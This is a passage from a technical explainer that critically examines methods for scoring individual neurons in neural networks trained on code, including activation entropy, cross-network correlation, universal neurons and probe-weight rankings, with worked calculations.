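A stricter test would pair each complex method with a simple one of about the same length. The sample would then include long methods without branches, like `buildMenu`, and short ones with many conditions. The accuracy of a neuron that only detects length would drop to about 50%, while that of a neuron that responds to branching would stay well above that. Comparing methods just below the limit, with complexities of 8 or 9, to those just above it, with complexities of 10 or 11, would then show how finely the neuron measures branching.

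### The "hash" neuron

The highest score in either paper is the 91% for "hash" in the code2vec autoencoder. The neuron may have little to do with cryptography and mostly be picking out `hashCode` methods, which typically look like this:

```java
public int hashCode() {
    return name != null ? name.hashCode() : 0;
}
```

This is a conjecture, because the papers don't list the methods in the "hash" sample. Rabin and colleagues provide some support for it. They found that `hashCode` was among the ten most frequent method names in their Java collection, and they showed that such methods are easy to recognise. A classifier that used only the presence or absence of 33 hand-picked features found 94% of the `hashCode` methods in a balanced test, and 97% of the methods it picked out were correct. The two features they chose for `hashCode` were the term `hashCode` itself and the `? :` operator, and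 the body of the example above contains both.

Code2vec's training also fits the conjecture. The network learns to predict method names from millions of examples, and `hashCode` is a common name, so its vectors probably distinguish `hashCode` methods clearly from others. The autoencoder would then only need to preserve that distinction.

The other scores also suggest that the neuron doesn't respond to cryptography. If it did, one would expect some neuron in the same autoencoder to do well on "crypt", but the best reaches only 61%. The score for the combined label, "hash" or "crypt", is 79%. A neuron that responded to 91% of the "hash" methods and 9% of all others, including the "crypt" methods, would also score 79% if about 70% of the positives were "hash" methods, though the paper doesn't give the real proportion.

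One could test the conjecture by removing every method named exactly `hashCode` from the sample and scoring the neuron again. If the neuron still scored around 90% on names like `hashPassword` and `computeHash`, the conjecture would be wrong.

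## Scoring neurons by how varied their activations are

The threshold test can find only properties that someone has labeled. A neuron that responds to some other property will probably score about 50% on every label and look useless. Saletta and Ferretti therefore also scored neurons without labels, using activation entropy, which measures how varied a neuron's activations are over many methods. They used this score in both of their neuron papers, but concluded in 2021 that the most interesting neurons have low entropy and in 2023 that they have high entropy.

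### Computing the entropy

In information theory, entropy measures how unpredictable a source of symbols is. If the source sends symbol $i$ with probability $p_i$, its entropy is

$$H = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

A source that always sends the same symbol has an entropy of 0, and one that sends $q$ symbols equally often has an entropy of $\ln q$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

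A neuron outputs numbers, not symbols, so the procedure first sorts the numbers into intervals:

1. Divide the range from zero to the highest activation in the training data into 1,000 equal intervals.
2. Run 10,000 randomly chosen methods through the network and count how many of the neuron's activations fall into each interval.
3. Discard the empty intervals and turn the remaining counts into probabilities with a function called softmax.
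4. Compute the entropy of these probabilities.

The highest possible score is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats.

The 2021 paper describes using one common range for all three layers tested, which makes the score depend on a neuron's scale. If the highest activation anywhere is 40, each interval is 0.04 wide. A neuron whose activations lie between 0 and 2 can fall in only about 50 intervals, so its entropy can't exceed $\ln 50$, or 3.9. Multiplying that neuron's incoming weights and bias by 20 and dividing its outgoing weights by 20 would leave the autoencoder's output unchanged, but the neuron's activations would run from 0 to 40 and its entropy could rise by up to 3 nats. Saletta and Ferretti also looked at each entropy relative to the maximum possible for the number of intervals the neuron used, which removes part of this effect.

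### A problem with the softmax step

Softmax turns a list of counts $c_i$ into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each count and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}}.$$

Softmax is an odd choice for counts. Suppose a neuron outputs zero for 9,000 of the 10,000 methods, and its other activations fall into two intervals, with 600 in one and 400 in the other. The ordinary frequencies are 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, which give an entropy of 0.39 nats. With softmax, the interval containing the zeros is $e^{8400}$ times as probable as the one with 600 activations, so the entropy is practically 0. A neuron that is active on 10% of methods would get practically the same score as one that is never active.

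This calculation follows the algorithm printed in both papers, but the code Saletta and Ferretti ran may differ. For example, they may have divided the counts by 10,000 before applying softmax. The table compares the results for the neuron above and for a nearly silent one, which outputs zero for 9,950 methods and has its other 50 activations in 50 different intervals.

| Source of the probabilities | Active on 10% of methods | Active on 0.5% of methods |
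|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frequencies | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Softmax of the counts | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Softmax of the counts divided by 10,000 | 1.01 | 3.91 |

With the divided counts, the score is close to the logarithm of the number of intervals the neuron's activations fall into, no matter how rarely they fall into each one. The nearly silent neuron would therefore get a high score.

The entropies in the 2021 paper suggest that the code used neither version of softmax. The paper plots one neuron with an entropy of 0.3 and another with 5.8. Softmax of the divided counts can't produce 0.3, because the lowest nonzero entropy it can give is about 0.58. Softmax of the raw counts is very unlikely to produce 5.8, because more than 300 intervals would need almost equal counts. A difference of 5 between two counts already makes one interval about 150 times as probable as the other. Ordinary frequencies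 can easily produce both values. The rest of this section assumes that the published entropies come from ordinary frequencies and natural logarithms, or something close to them.

### Three groups of neurons

Both papers divide the neurons into three groups by entropy. Many neurons have an entropy at or near zero. These are mostly dead neurons, whose activation is zero on all or nearly all inputs, and Saletta and Ferretti suggest that removing them could make the network smaller. Another large group has high entropies, which form a bell-shaped distribution. The activations of these neurons spread over a wide range, with fairly similar numbers of methods in each interval. A smaller group falls between these two, and its neurons output zero for most methods and a positive number for the rest. In the 2021 paper, this group has entropies between 0.03 and 1.

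The proportions depend on the embedding. In the 2023 paper, about half of the ast2vec autoencoder's neurons have entropy above 3, and the others are at or near zero. The doc2vec autoencoder has a smaller share of neurons near zero. The authors infer that the ast2vec autoencoder can rebuild its input while making little use of many of its neurons.

Entropy also limits how often a neuron can be silent. Suppose a neuron is active on a fraction $a$ of methods. Its entropy is highest if those activations spread evenly over the 999 intervals above the lowest one, which gives

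$$H_{\max} = a\ln\frac{1}{a} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1}{1-a} + a\ln 999.$$

For $a = 0.1$ this is about 1.02, so a neuron that is inactive on 90% of methods can't score much above 1. To score above 3, a neuron must be active on at least a third of methods.

### Low entropy as a sign of specialisation

Saletta and Ferretti argued in 2021 that a neuron active on only a small set of methods may be responding to something those methods share. High-entropy neurons, by contrast, seemed "barely useful for characterising program properties". To check this, they selected nine low-entropy neurons from the ast2vec autoencoder, one from the 100-neuron layer and eight from the 200-neuron layer, and looked at the methods that activated them most. They print the top ten methods for two of the nine.

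All ten methods for neuron 124 (labeled neuron 148 in the text) come from Liferay Portal, a web platform, and belong to classes that fetch records from its database. The method names follow a pattern, as in `getByUuid_PrevAndNext` and `getByCompanyId_PrevAndNext`. Saletta and Ferretti conclude that the methods not only come from the same repository but also share a purpose.

The grouping is real, but the embedding had probably already made it. Liferay's developers use a tool to generate these classes, so the ten methods are probably near-copies that differ mainly in the names of database fields. Near-copies have almost the same ast2vec vector, so they activate any neuron about equally. The list therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder learned to recognise database lookups in general. Lookup methods from another project would be a better test.

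The ten methods for neuron 151 come from five projects, including the search engine Elasticsearch and the database Cassandra. Saletta and Ferretti read the methods' source code as well as their names and could not find a shared property. Seven of the ten belong to classes with "Test" in their names, such as `IndicesServiceTests`, so the neuron may be related to test code. This is weak evidence because Java projects contain many tests. If half of the methods in the sample were tests, about one in six random lists of ten methods would contain seven or more tests.

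Both example neurons have low entropy, but the authors could describe only neuron 124's list. They don't print lists for high-entropy neurons. Those lists might be just as uniform, since a repository with hundreds of near-identical methods could fill the top ten of many neurons.

### High entropy and the complexity label

In 2023, Saletta and Ferretti compared entropy with the results of the threshold test. All 40 neurons that had scored above 80% on complexity, 39 of them for ast2vec, had an entropy above 3. They concluded that high-entropy neurons "appear to be the most interesting", but did not comment on the change from 2021.

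The association is strong. If entropy were unrelated to accuracy, about half of the 39 ast2vec neurons that scored above 80% should have had an entropy of 3 or less, but none did. High entropy is still far from enough to identify a good classifier. About 165 ast2vec neurons have an entropy above 3, and only about one in four of them scored above 80%. The authors note that some high-entropy neurons do badly on the task. Discarding the low-entropy half of the network would have saved some work without losing any good complexity classifier, but most of the remaining neurons would still have been poor ones.

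Part of the association is also unavoidable, because a dead neuron can't classify anything. It would be more informative to leave out the dead neurons and check whether accuracy still rises with entropy among the rest.

The 2021 and 2023 conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the two papers use different tests of what makes a neuron interesting. A neuron that responds only to generated database code would have a distinctive list of top methods, but it would score close to 50% on complexity unless such code was unusually complex or simple. None of the 2023 labels could reveal this kind of specialisation. A neuron whose activation rises gradually with method size would score well on complexity, but its top methods might have nothing in common except their length.

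The high entropies again suggest that Saletta and Ferretti's 39 good classifiers respond to length or something like it. Each is active on at least a third of methods, which is probably far more than the share of complex ones. If one method in 50 were complex, a neuron active only on complex methods would have an entropy of at most 0.24, by the formula above. It would belong to the low-entropy group, yet it would score 100% on the threshold test. Saletta and Ferretti found no neuron like this.

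### Whether varied activations make a neuron important

Saletta and Ferretti (2023) say that entropy grades neurons by their importance in the network because it measures how informative each one is. But the formula includes neither the program property nor the network's output, so a neuron could have high entropy because its activations vary with a formatting detail that the next layer ignores.

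In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) tested the connection directly by removing neurons from small networks trained to classify handwritten digits, clothing and colour photographs. They ranked the hidden neurons by entropy, set more and more of them to zero in that order, and measured the classification error each time. To calculate entropy, they divided activations into only two intervals (zero and above zero for ReLU neurons), because finer divisions barely changed the ranking.

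Neurons with very low entropy were removable in one clear case. In the third hidden layer of a network that classified photographs, only about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Setting the others to zero had a negligible effect, while removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything.

A neuron with high entropy isn't necessarily useful, because it may be tracking a varied feature of the image that is irrelevant to the classes, as Amjad and colleagues point out. A useful neuron can also have low entropy. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is active for all images of one class and no others detects that class perfectly, but its entropy is 0.33 nats, less than half of the two-interval maximum of 0.69.

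Their results also depended on which neurons they ranked together. When they ranked both hidden layers of the digit network together, removing the low-entropy neurons did more damage than removing neurons at random. Most of those neurons were in the first hidden layer, where entropies were generally lower, and the second layer depended on their output. When they ranked each layer of the clothing network separately, removing low-entropy neurons from the first hidden layer did less damage than removing random ones. Amjad and colleagues therefore advise against comparing such scores across layers. Saletta and Ferretti pooled the three layers they tested and reported in 2021 that high entropies, relative to each neuron's maximum, were more common in the smaller layers. Some of the entropy differences between their neurons may therefore be due more to the layers than to the individual neurons.

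Entropy scores have the same limits when used to shrink image networks. *An Entropy-based Pruning Method for CNN Compression* (2017) removes filters, which are units that a network applies across a whole image, if their activations have low entropy. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) points out that a filter can have high entropy even though all its activations are tiny and contribute little. It corrects for this by multiplying the entropy by the filter's average activation. *The Simpler The Better* (2024) records only whether a neuron is on or off, so a neuron that is always on has zero entropy, just like one that is always off. The always-on neuron still passes its weighted sum through unchanged, and the next layer could absorb that calculation.

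Recent work on language models mostly uses "entropy" for quantities other than activation entropy. *TopK Language Models* (2025) computes a neuron's average response to each token in the vocabulary, turns these averages into probabilities, and takes their entropy. This token entropy is low when the neuron responds to only a few tokens. If a neuron is active only on `return`, but with a strength that varies widely with the surrounding code, its token entropy is zero, but its activation entropy could be high in a file consisting largely of `return` statements.

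*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) uses the entropy over programming languages instead, and *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* treats that score as insufficient without causal evidence. The "entropy neurons" in *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) are named for the entropy of the language model's output, not of their own activations. They change how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, while hardly changing the order in which it ranks them.

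### Comparing what two neurons respond to

Entropy gives each neuron a number but doesn't show whether two neurons respond to the same methods. In 2023, Saletta and Ferretti added a pairwise comparison for this purpose. They treat any neuron as defining a "concept", namely whatever the methods that activate it strongly have in common, whether or not a person could name it. They then check whether a second neuron separates the same methods:

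1. Choose a reference neuron and a comparison neuron.
2. Sort the methods by the reference neuron's activation and split them into three equal parts.
3. Discard the middle third, which contains the doubtful cases.
4. Draw equally large random samples from the lowest and highest thirds, and record the comparison neuron's activation for each method.
5. Use the Mann-Whitney U test to check whether the activations from the lowest third tend to be smaller than those from the highest third.

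The Mann-Whitney test uses the order of the activations, not their size. Suppose the comparison neuron outputs 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 for four methods from the lowest third, and 0.3, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5 for four from the highest. In 13 of the 16 possible pairs with one method from each third (81%), the method from the highest third has the larger activation. If the two neurons were unrelated, a result at least this one-sided would occur 10% of the time. Saletta and Ferretti count a test as successful only if this probability is below 1%, so eight methods would be too few here.

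They ran the comparison on every pair of the 330 ast2vec neurons. The test tended to succeed when both neurons had high entropy. When the reference was a neuron that classified complexity well, comparisons with low-entropy neurons always failed. The paper concludes that high-entropy neurons can approximate one another's classifications, and that a neuron's entropy is related to how rare its concept is.

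The failures occur partly because the methods are split into thirds. If a reference neuron is active on only 10% of methods, those methods fill less than a third of the "highest" group. The remaining 70% of that group have an activation of zero, like the lowest group, and are sorted there arbitrarily. Even an exact copy of the reference neuron would output zero for most methods in both groups. The test is therefore less likely to find a match for a low-entropy neuron, and some concepts may look rare only for this reason. Comparing the methods on which the neuron is active with those on which it is inactive would avoid the problem.

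A success shows only that the comparison neuron tends to be more active on methods from the highest third, and this tendency can be slight if the samples are large. With 200 methods from each third, the test succeeds once the neuron is more active on the method from the highest third in about 57% of pairs. If both sets of activations follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off on the neuron then classifies only about 55% of the methods correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. With 1,000 methods from each third, about 53% of pairs is enough, which corresponds to an accuracy of 52%.

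Saletta and Ferretti interpret a successful test as a sign that the two groups have different medians and that a usable cut-off probably exists. With ReLU neurons, the test can succeed even when the medians are equal. Suppose the comparison neuron outputs zero on 90% of the methods from the lowest third and on 70% of those from the highest. Both medians are zero, yet the test would succeed easily with 200 methods in each group. The best cut-off, just above zero, would classify 60% of the methods correctly.

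The same gap between significance and prediction appears in genetics. *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015) discusses studies that linked many genetic variants to complex diseases with high statistical significance but did little to help predict outcomes for individual patients. For neurons, a direct solution would be to report the accuracy of each pair's best cut-off on held-out methods.

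The number of tests matters as well. Testing 330 neurons against one another in both roles takes 108,570 comparisons, of which about 1,100 would pass at the 1% level even if all the neurons were unrelated. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), which looks for neurons that respond differently to original and AI-written prose, uses a stricter threshold. It divides its significance level of 0.001 by the 98,304 neurons tested, so each neuron needs a p-value below about one in a hundred million. It then ranks the neurons by effect size, which is the difference between the two average activations divided by their typical spread, so a significant but tiny difference ranks low.

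Chance probably explains few of the successes among high-entropy neurons, because all the decoder's neurons receive their information from the same 30 units. A more likely explanation is redundancy, meaning that many neurons carry the same information about the input. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring redundancy by adding up the information that each neuron carries about a chosen target on its own, then dividing the sum by the information that all of them carry together. Three neurons score 3 if each copies a yes-or-no property, and 0 if they reveal the property only when all three are read together. If a group of good complexity classifiers scored close to the number of neurons in the group, the autoencoder would have stored much the same signal many times, and finding 39 such neurons would be hardly stronger evidence of a learned complexity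 detector than finding one.

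## Scoring neurons by agreement between separately trained networks

Activation entropy is computed from one network at a time, so it can't distinguish a neuron that reflects something in the code from one that arose by chance during training. In 2021 Saletta and Ferretti also tried cross-network correlation, a score that compares several networks and needs no labels. Two networks that start from different random weights, or learn from different samples, end up with different weights. If each still develops a neuron whose activation rises and falls on the same methods, the cause is probably the data or the task rather than chance.

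### The maximum-correlation score

The score uses the Pearson correlation $\rho$, as in the scoring of neuron descriptions. It ranges from 1 to −1, where one list of numbers falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and is 0 when they have no linear relation. For neuron $i$, with activations $x_i$ on a set of inputs, the score is

$$\text{score}(i) = \max_{m,\,j}\,\lvert\rho(x_i, y_{m,j})\rvert,$$

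where $m$ runs over the other networks and $j$ over the neurons in each. Suppose a neuron outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 for four methods, and another network has neurons that output (0, 10, 20, 30) and (1, 0, 0, 1) for the same methods. The correlations are 1 and 0, so the neuron scores 1. Its partner's activations are ten times as large, but correlation ignores scale, which avoids one of the problems with the entropy score.

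The formula comes from machine translation. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained 18 LSTM networks on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into five other languages, with three networks per language, and the remaining three were autoencoders that reproduced the English. They treated the 500 coordinates of the top encoder layer as the neurons. To check the ranking, they set neurons to zero in an English–Spanish network and measured how far BLEU fell, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Erasing the top 50 neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 or 3 points for the bottom 50.

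Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, found much the same with a version of the score that omits the absolute value. Removing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered performance by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. They also ranked neurons by statistics from a single network, such as the variance of each neuron's activations. Those rankings shared less than 10% of their top 50 neurons with the cross-network ranking, and removing their top neurons lowered performance less. Variance and entropy both tend to grow as activations spread out, so agreement between networks may well be a better guide to importance than entropy, though Dalvi and colleagues didn't test entropy.

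Scoring neurons by correlation without taking its absolute value can miss real matches. Bau and colleagues found a neuron in an English–Arabic network that responds to verb tense. Its closest counterpart in any other network also responds to tense, but with the opposite sign, and the correlation between the two is −0.69.

Some high-ranking neurons track properties that a parser could label. In all three English–Chinese networks, the neuron that best detected whether a word was inside parentheses, quotes or brackets ranked fifth of 500. But many top neurons track a word's position in the sentence, which accounts for 92% of the variation in one neuron's activation. Separately trained networks agree on whatever is useful and easy to represent, and for networks trained on code that could easily be the length of the method.

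The tense neuron also gives a reason to expect less from autoencoders. Its best match had an absolute correlation between 0.50 and 0.69 for each of the five target languages, but only 0.33 in the three autoencoders. Bau and colleagues infer that a network develops a tense neuron when it has to translate, but not when it only has to copy its input, which is all that Saletta and Ferretti's networks do.

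### Thirty autoencoders trained on Java methods

Saletta and Ferretti trained 30 autoencoders of the same design on ast2vec vectors, each on a different random sample of the training set. They tested 330 neurons per network, so each neuron could be matched with any of 9,570 neurons in the other 29 networks.

Most neurons scored either 0 or above 0.8, and the rest scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Saletta and Ferretti attribute the high scores, at least in part, to dead neurons, which carry little information. They regard scores of 0.4 to 0.6 as too weak to matter, so they reject the score as a way to find neurons that detect program properties.

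The correlation is undefined for dead neurons, which always output zero. It divides by the standard deviation of each neuron's activations, which is zero for a dead neuron, so the result is 0/0. A programmer can set this to 0, which puts dead neurons at the bottom of the ranking, or to 1, on the grounds that two lists of zeros are identical, which puts them at the top. A programmer can also leave them out. The paper doesn't mention which option it used, but with so many dead neurons, the choice determines a large part of the ranking.

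An almost dead neuron has a defined but misleading correlation. Suppose two neurons in different networks are active on the same method, perhaps an enormous generated one, and silent on the other 9,999 in the dataset. Their correlation is exactly 1. If one of them is also active on a second method, with equal strength, the correlation is still 0.71.

The scores of exactly 0 most likely belong to neurons that never activate, because a neuron with varied activations would correlate at least slightly with one of 9,570 others by chance. The scores above 0.8 probably belong to neurons that activate on only a few unusual methods. The paper's entropy analysis supports this second explanation, since it found that the neurons with near-zero entropy are exactly those with the highest correlation scores.

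If that statement is accurate, the experiment supports a more interesting conclusion than the authors draw. All the regularly active neurons scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so none had a close counterpart in any of the other 29 networks. That would include any neuron that classified complexity as well as the one that reached 89% in the threshold test.

Such neurons can exist in every network without closely matching each other. If two neurons each have a correlation of 0.7 with method length and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is 0.49. Now suppose all the autoencoders preserve the same 30 independent signals, one for each unit of the middle layer, but every neuron mixes them at random. Ignoring the effect of the ReLU, the best of 9,570 matches would typically be about 0.65. Scores of 0.4 to 0.6 are therefore no evidence that networks trained on code learn the same individual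 neurons, even if they preserve the same information.

### Subtracting what a random mixture would score

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, included this kind of comparison in the score. The GPT-2 models they studied, which are early general-purpose language models, differed only in their random starting weights. They counted feed-forward units as neurons and recorded their activations over 100 million tokens of mixed text.

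For each neuron, they found the best correlation with any neuron in another model, as before. They then multiplied the other model's activations, one layer at a time, by a random matrix, which replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer. The best correlation with any of these mixtures is the baseline. Subtracting it and averaging over the other models gives the excess correlation:

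$$\text{excess}(i) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}\right).$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with a random mixture. A neuron with a best match of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.7 has an excess of only 0.1, because a random mixture matches it nearly as well as the best real neuron. With a baseline of 0.2, the excess is 0.6, and the match depends on that particular real neuron.

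Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, and acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) are universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT2-small. They suggest that larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons, but they would need to test more models to confirm this.

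Many universal neurons are easy to describe. Some respond to one word or to words that begin with a particular letter, others to whether the previous token contained a comma, and others to a topic such as medicine. Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, whereas other neurons tend to have a bell-shaped distribution of values before the activation function is applied. This fits Saletta and Ferretti's 2021 preference for low-entropy neurons better than their 2023 preference for high-entropy ones.

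The baseline doesn't correct for almost-dead neurons. Two neurons that are active only on the same single input have a correlation of 1, while a random mixture matches much less well because it also contains the activity of every other neuron in the layer. The excess over the baseline could therefore be close to 1. Something similar happens in GPT-2, where Gurnee and colleagues count 105 neurons that respond to the beginning-of-sequence marker among the universal neurons that seem to duplicate one another. For the Java autoencoders, one would also have to require a minimum level of activity, such as 1% of methods. Exactly constant neurons would need separate treatment because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which is zero for them.

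### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked the excess correlation during the training of five GPT-2 Small models. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 training steps to 5.7% after 300,000. This share depends heavily on the threshold used. At 300,000 steps, 11.3% of neurons had an excess above 0.4, and 2.4% had one above 0.6.

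More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. If universality were reassigned at random at each checkpoint, only about 5% would stay universal. But training changes a network gradually, so a neuron is likely to behave much as it did earlier whether or not other networks have one like it. Comparing how much the activations of universal and non-universal neurons changed over the same period would be more informative.

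Nandan and colleagues also found that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while setting all the non-universal ones to zero changed them very little. If so, GPT-2 Small works almost as usual with about 94% of its feed-forward neurons switched off, which is surprising enough to need replication. The experiment also lacks a control that zeroes an equally large group of randomly chosen neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so the fairest control would be non-universal neurons with equally large weights. Without one, the damage could be due to the size of the weights rather than the agreement between models.

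### When separate networks should agree

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) assume that a few hidden variables generate the inputs, and they analyze mathematically when a classifier trained to the best possible solution recovers those variables. For code, these variables might include the amount of branching and the amount of text.

If a network has at least as many neurons as there are variables relevant to the labels, the part of its activations that affects the classification is provably a linear mixture of those variables. Two networks can therefore contain the same information without having any neuron in common. Suppose one network has a neuron for branching $b$ and another for text $t$, while a second network has neurons that compute $b + t$ and $b - t$. If $b$ and $t$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, every correlation between a neuron in one network and a neuron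 in the other is 0.71 in size, even though either network's activations can be calculated exactly from the other's. With too few neurons, the best solution is generally not linear, so even a linear relationship between the two networks is not guaranteed.

Zhou and Klindt need much stronger conditions to get one variable per neuron. The number of neurons must equal the number of variables, activations can't be negative, and a penalty must favour small activations. The variables must also be non-negative and usually small. Networks that meet these conditions would contain the same neurons up to order and scale, so every neuron's maximum-correlation score would be 1. In simulations, the result held under moderate violations of several assumptions, but allowing negative variables degraded it severely.

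Saletta and Ferretti's autoencoders meet the condition on negative activations because they use ReLU neurons. The proofs cover classifiers trained with labels, so they don't apply directly to autoencoders. Nobody knows how many variables underlie a collection of Java methods, either. Still, the conditions are so restrictive that a lack of matching neurons is hardly surprising.

The theory also predicts that neurons with a clear meaning are more likely to have counterparts in other networks. Zhou and Klindt tested this by comparing each neuron's maximum absolute correlation with an automatic measure of its interpretability. The two were positively related in all 12 comparisons among four image networks, and more weakly among three language models, GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama. For neurons recorded from two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant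 at the 5% level. The language models received only single common words, so the test couldn't reveal neurons that depend on context, such as one that detects whether a token is inside a loop.

### Agreement between code and other text in one network

Of these comparisons between networks, only Saletta and Ferretti's used networks trained specifically on code. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, also use code, but they compare kinds of text within one general-purpose language model to find out whether the same neurons matter for code, mathematics and English.

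The RACE score measures how consistently a neuron contributes to its block's output. Each neuron adds a vector to that output, and the score averages, over many tokens, the part of the vector that points in the same direction as the total. The score is lower if this part varies a lot. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer separately on Python problems, mathematics problems and Wikipedia text.

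They then divided the number of neurons in the top 1% for all three by the number in the top 1% for at least one. The result was 8.5% for feed-forward neurons and 26% for attention neurons, which are coordinates of the combined output of a layer's attention heads. The share of each top-1% list that is common to all three is larger than these percentages. If each list has 100 neurons, 8.5% means between 12 and 22 are on all three, depending on how many are on exactly two. For attention neurons, the range is 35 to 52. Unrelated lists would have almost no neurons in common, so even the feed-forward lists overlap far more than they would by chance.

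To find neurons more specific to code, Wang and colleagues removed those that also ranked highly on Wikipedia text. They then zeroed the top 1% of the remaining feed-forward neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B, about 3,500 in total. They did the same with a simpler ranking, by the average size of each neuron's activation. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | Unmodified | RACE neurons off | Most active neurons off |
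|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (Python) | 82.3 | 3.2 | 11.4 |
| HumanEval+ (Python) | 83.5 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.4 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 87.3 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 81.4 | 82.4 | 82.6 |

The model almost completely lost its ability to solve Python problems but kept its general knowledge. Removing an equally large set of neurons that consistently opposed the block's output did much less harm, leaving HumanEval+ at 84.8%, so removing 1% of the neurons doesn't by itself explain the loss. But the simpler ranking had most of the same effect, which suggests that filtering against Wikipedia text matters more than the details of the RACE score.

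Wang and colleagues also looked for neurons behind one program property, the use of Python comprehensions, which build a list or similar collection in one expression. They scored neurons on 1,000 statements containing comprehensions and switched off ten per layer. On MBPP+, the number of answers with a comprehension fell from 55 to 16. Switching off the same number of general code neurons reduced that number only to 44.

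The authors interpret this as steering the model's style. They report that 14 of the 16 remaining answers were correct, but that count excludes every answer without a comprehension. In their printed examples, the modified model sometimes writes a broken comprehension. Where the original model returned `[num ** 2 for num in nums]`, it returned `[num**2]`, and in another answer it wrote `[string for len(string) == size]`, which isn't valid Python. Part of the fall may therefore come from a damaged ability to write comprehensions rather than a weaker preference for them.

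## Ranking neurons with trained probes

The scores described so far measure each neuron separately, so they can miss a property that a network spreads over many neurons. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the activations, can combine many neurons, and its weights indicate how much it relies on each one. Sharma and colleagues trained probes on seven transformers, ranked the neurons by these weights, and concluded that over 95% of the neurons are redundant for four programming tasks. Much of that percentage results from how they counted neurons, and on two of the four tasks the probes did little better than guessing even with every neuron available.

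### Seven transformers and four tasks

BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on English text. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXCoder were pretrained on several programming languages, and the last two were also trained with information about data flow or syntax trees. CodeGPT-Java and CodeGPT-Python were pretrained on one language each. A neuron is again one coordinate of a layer's output, and each model has 9,984 of them across 13 layers.

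The tasks were:

- token tagging, which assigns a Java token to one of six classes, with 12,000 tokens for training the probe and 2,040 for testing it
- defect detection, which decides whether a C function is secure, with 2,732 test functions
- clone detection, which decides whether two fragments duplicate each other, with 10,766 test pairs
- code search, which decides whether an English description fits a piece of code, with 604 test pairs.

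For token tagging, Sharma and colleagues used the pretrained models without fine-tuning them. For the other three tasks, they fine-tuned each model on the task and then trained the probe on the fine-tuned model's activations.

### From probe weights to a ranking

The probe is a logistic regression. For each class $t$ it adds up the activations $x_i$, each multiplied by a weight $\theta_{i,t}$, and predicts the class with the highest total. Training chooses the weights that minimise

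$$-\sum_n \log p(t_n \mid x_n) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i,t} \lvert\theta_{i,t}\rvert + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,t} \theta_{i,t}^2.$$

The first term is large when the probe gives the correct class $t_n$ a low probability. The other two terms, together called the elastic net, penalise large weights. The absolute-value penalty pushes unhelpful weights to zero, while the squared penalty spreads weight over neurons that carry the same information. Sharma and colleagues set both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 0.00001, a default from earlier work on English models.

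They then rank the neurons by the absolute value of their weights, a method called Linguistic Correlation Analysis. An earlier version of the same paper, *Interpreting Pretrained Source-code Models using Neuron Redundancy Analyses* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2023), explains that the method keeps the top neurons for each class until they account for a chosen share of that class's total weight. Here are invented weights for four neurons and two classes.

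| Class | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| String | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.6 | 0 |

Suppose the chosen share is 80%. The absolute weights for "number" add up to 4.0, of which A has 50% and B 37.5%, so the method keeps both to reach 80%. B's weight is negative, so a high activation is evidence against "number", which is as informative as evidence for it. For "string" the total is 2.0, and C alone has 80% of it, so the method selects A, B and C overall.

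This ranking can mislead when neurons' activations differ in scale or when neurons duplicate each other. If D's activations were around 100 while A's stayed around 1, D would contribute 10 to the total for "number" and A only 2, yet D would rank last. Putting all activations on a common scale before training would prevent this, but the paper's description of the method doesn't include that step. If the network contained two identical copies of A, the squared penalty would be lowest with a weight of 1.0 on each ($1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, compared with $2^2 = 4$ for one copy alone). Both copies would then rank below B, although their shared signal is the most useful one.

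### Removing similar neurons and whole layers

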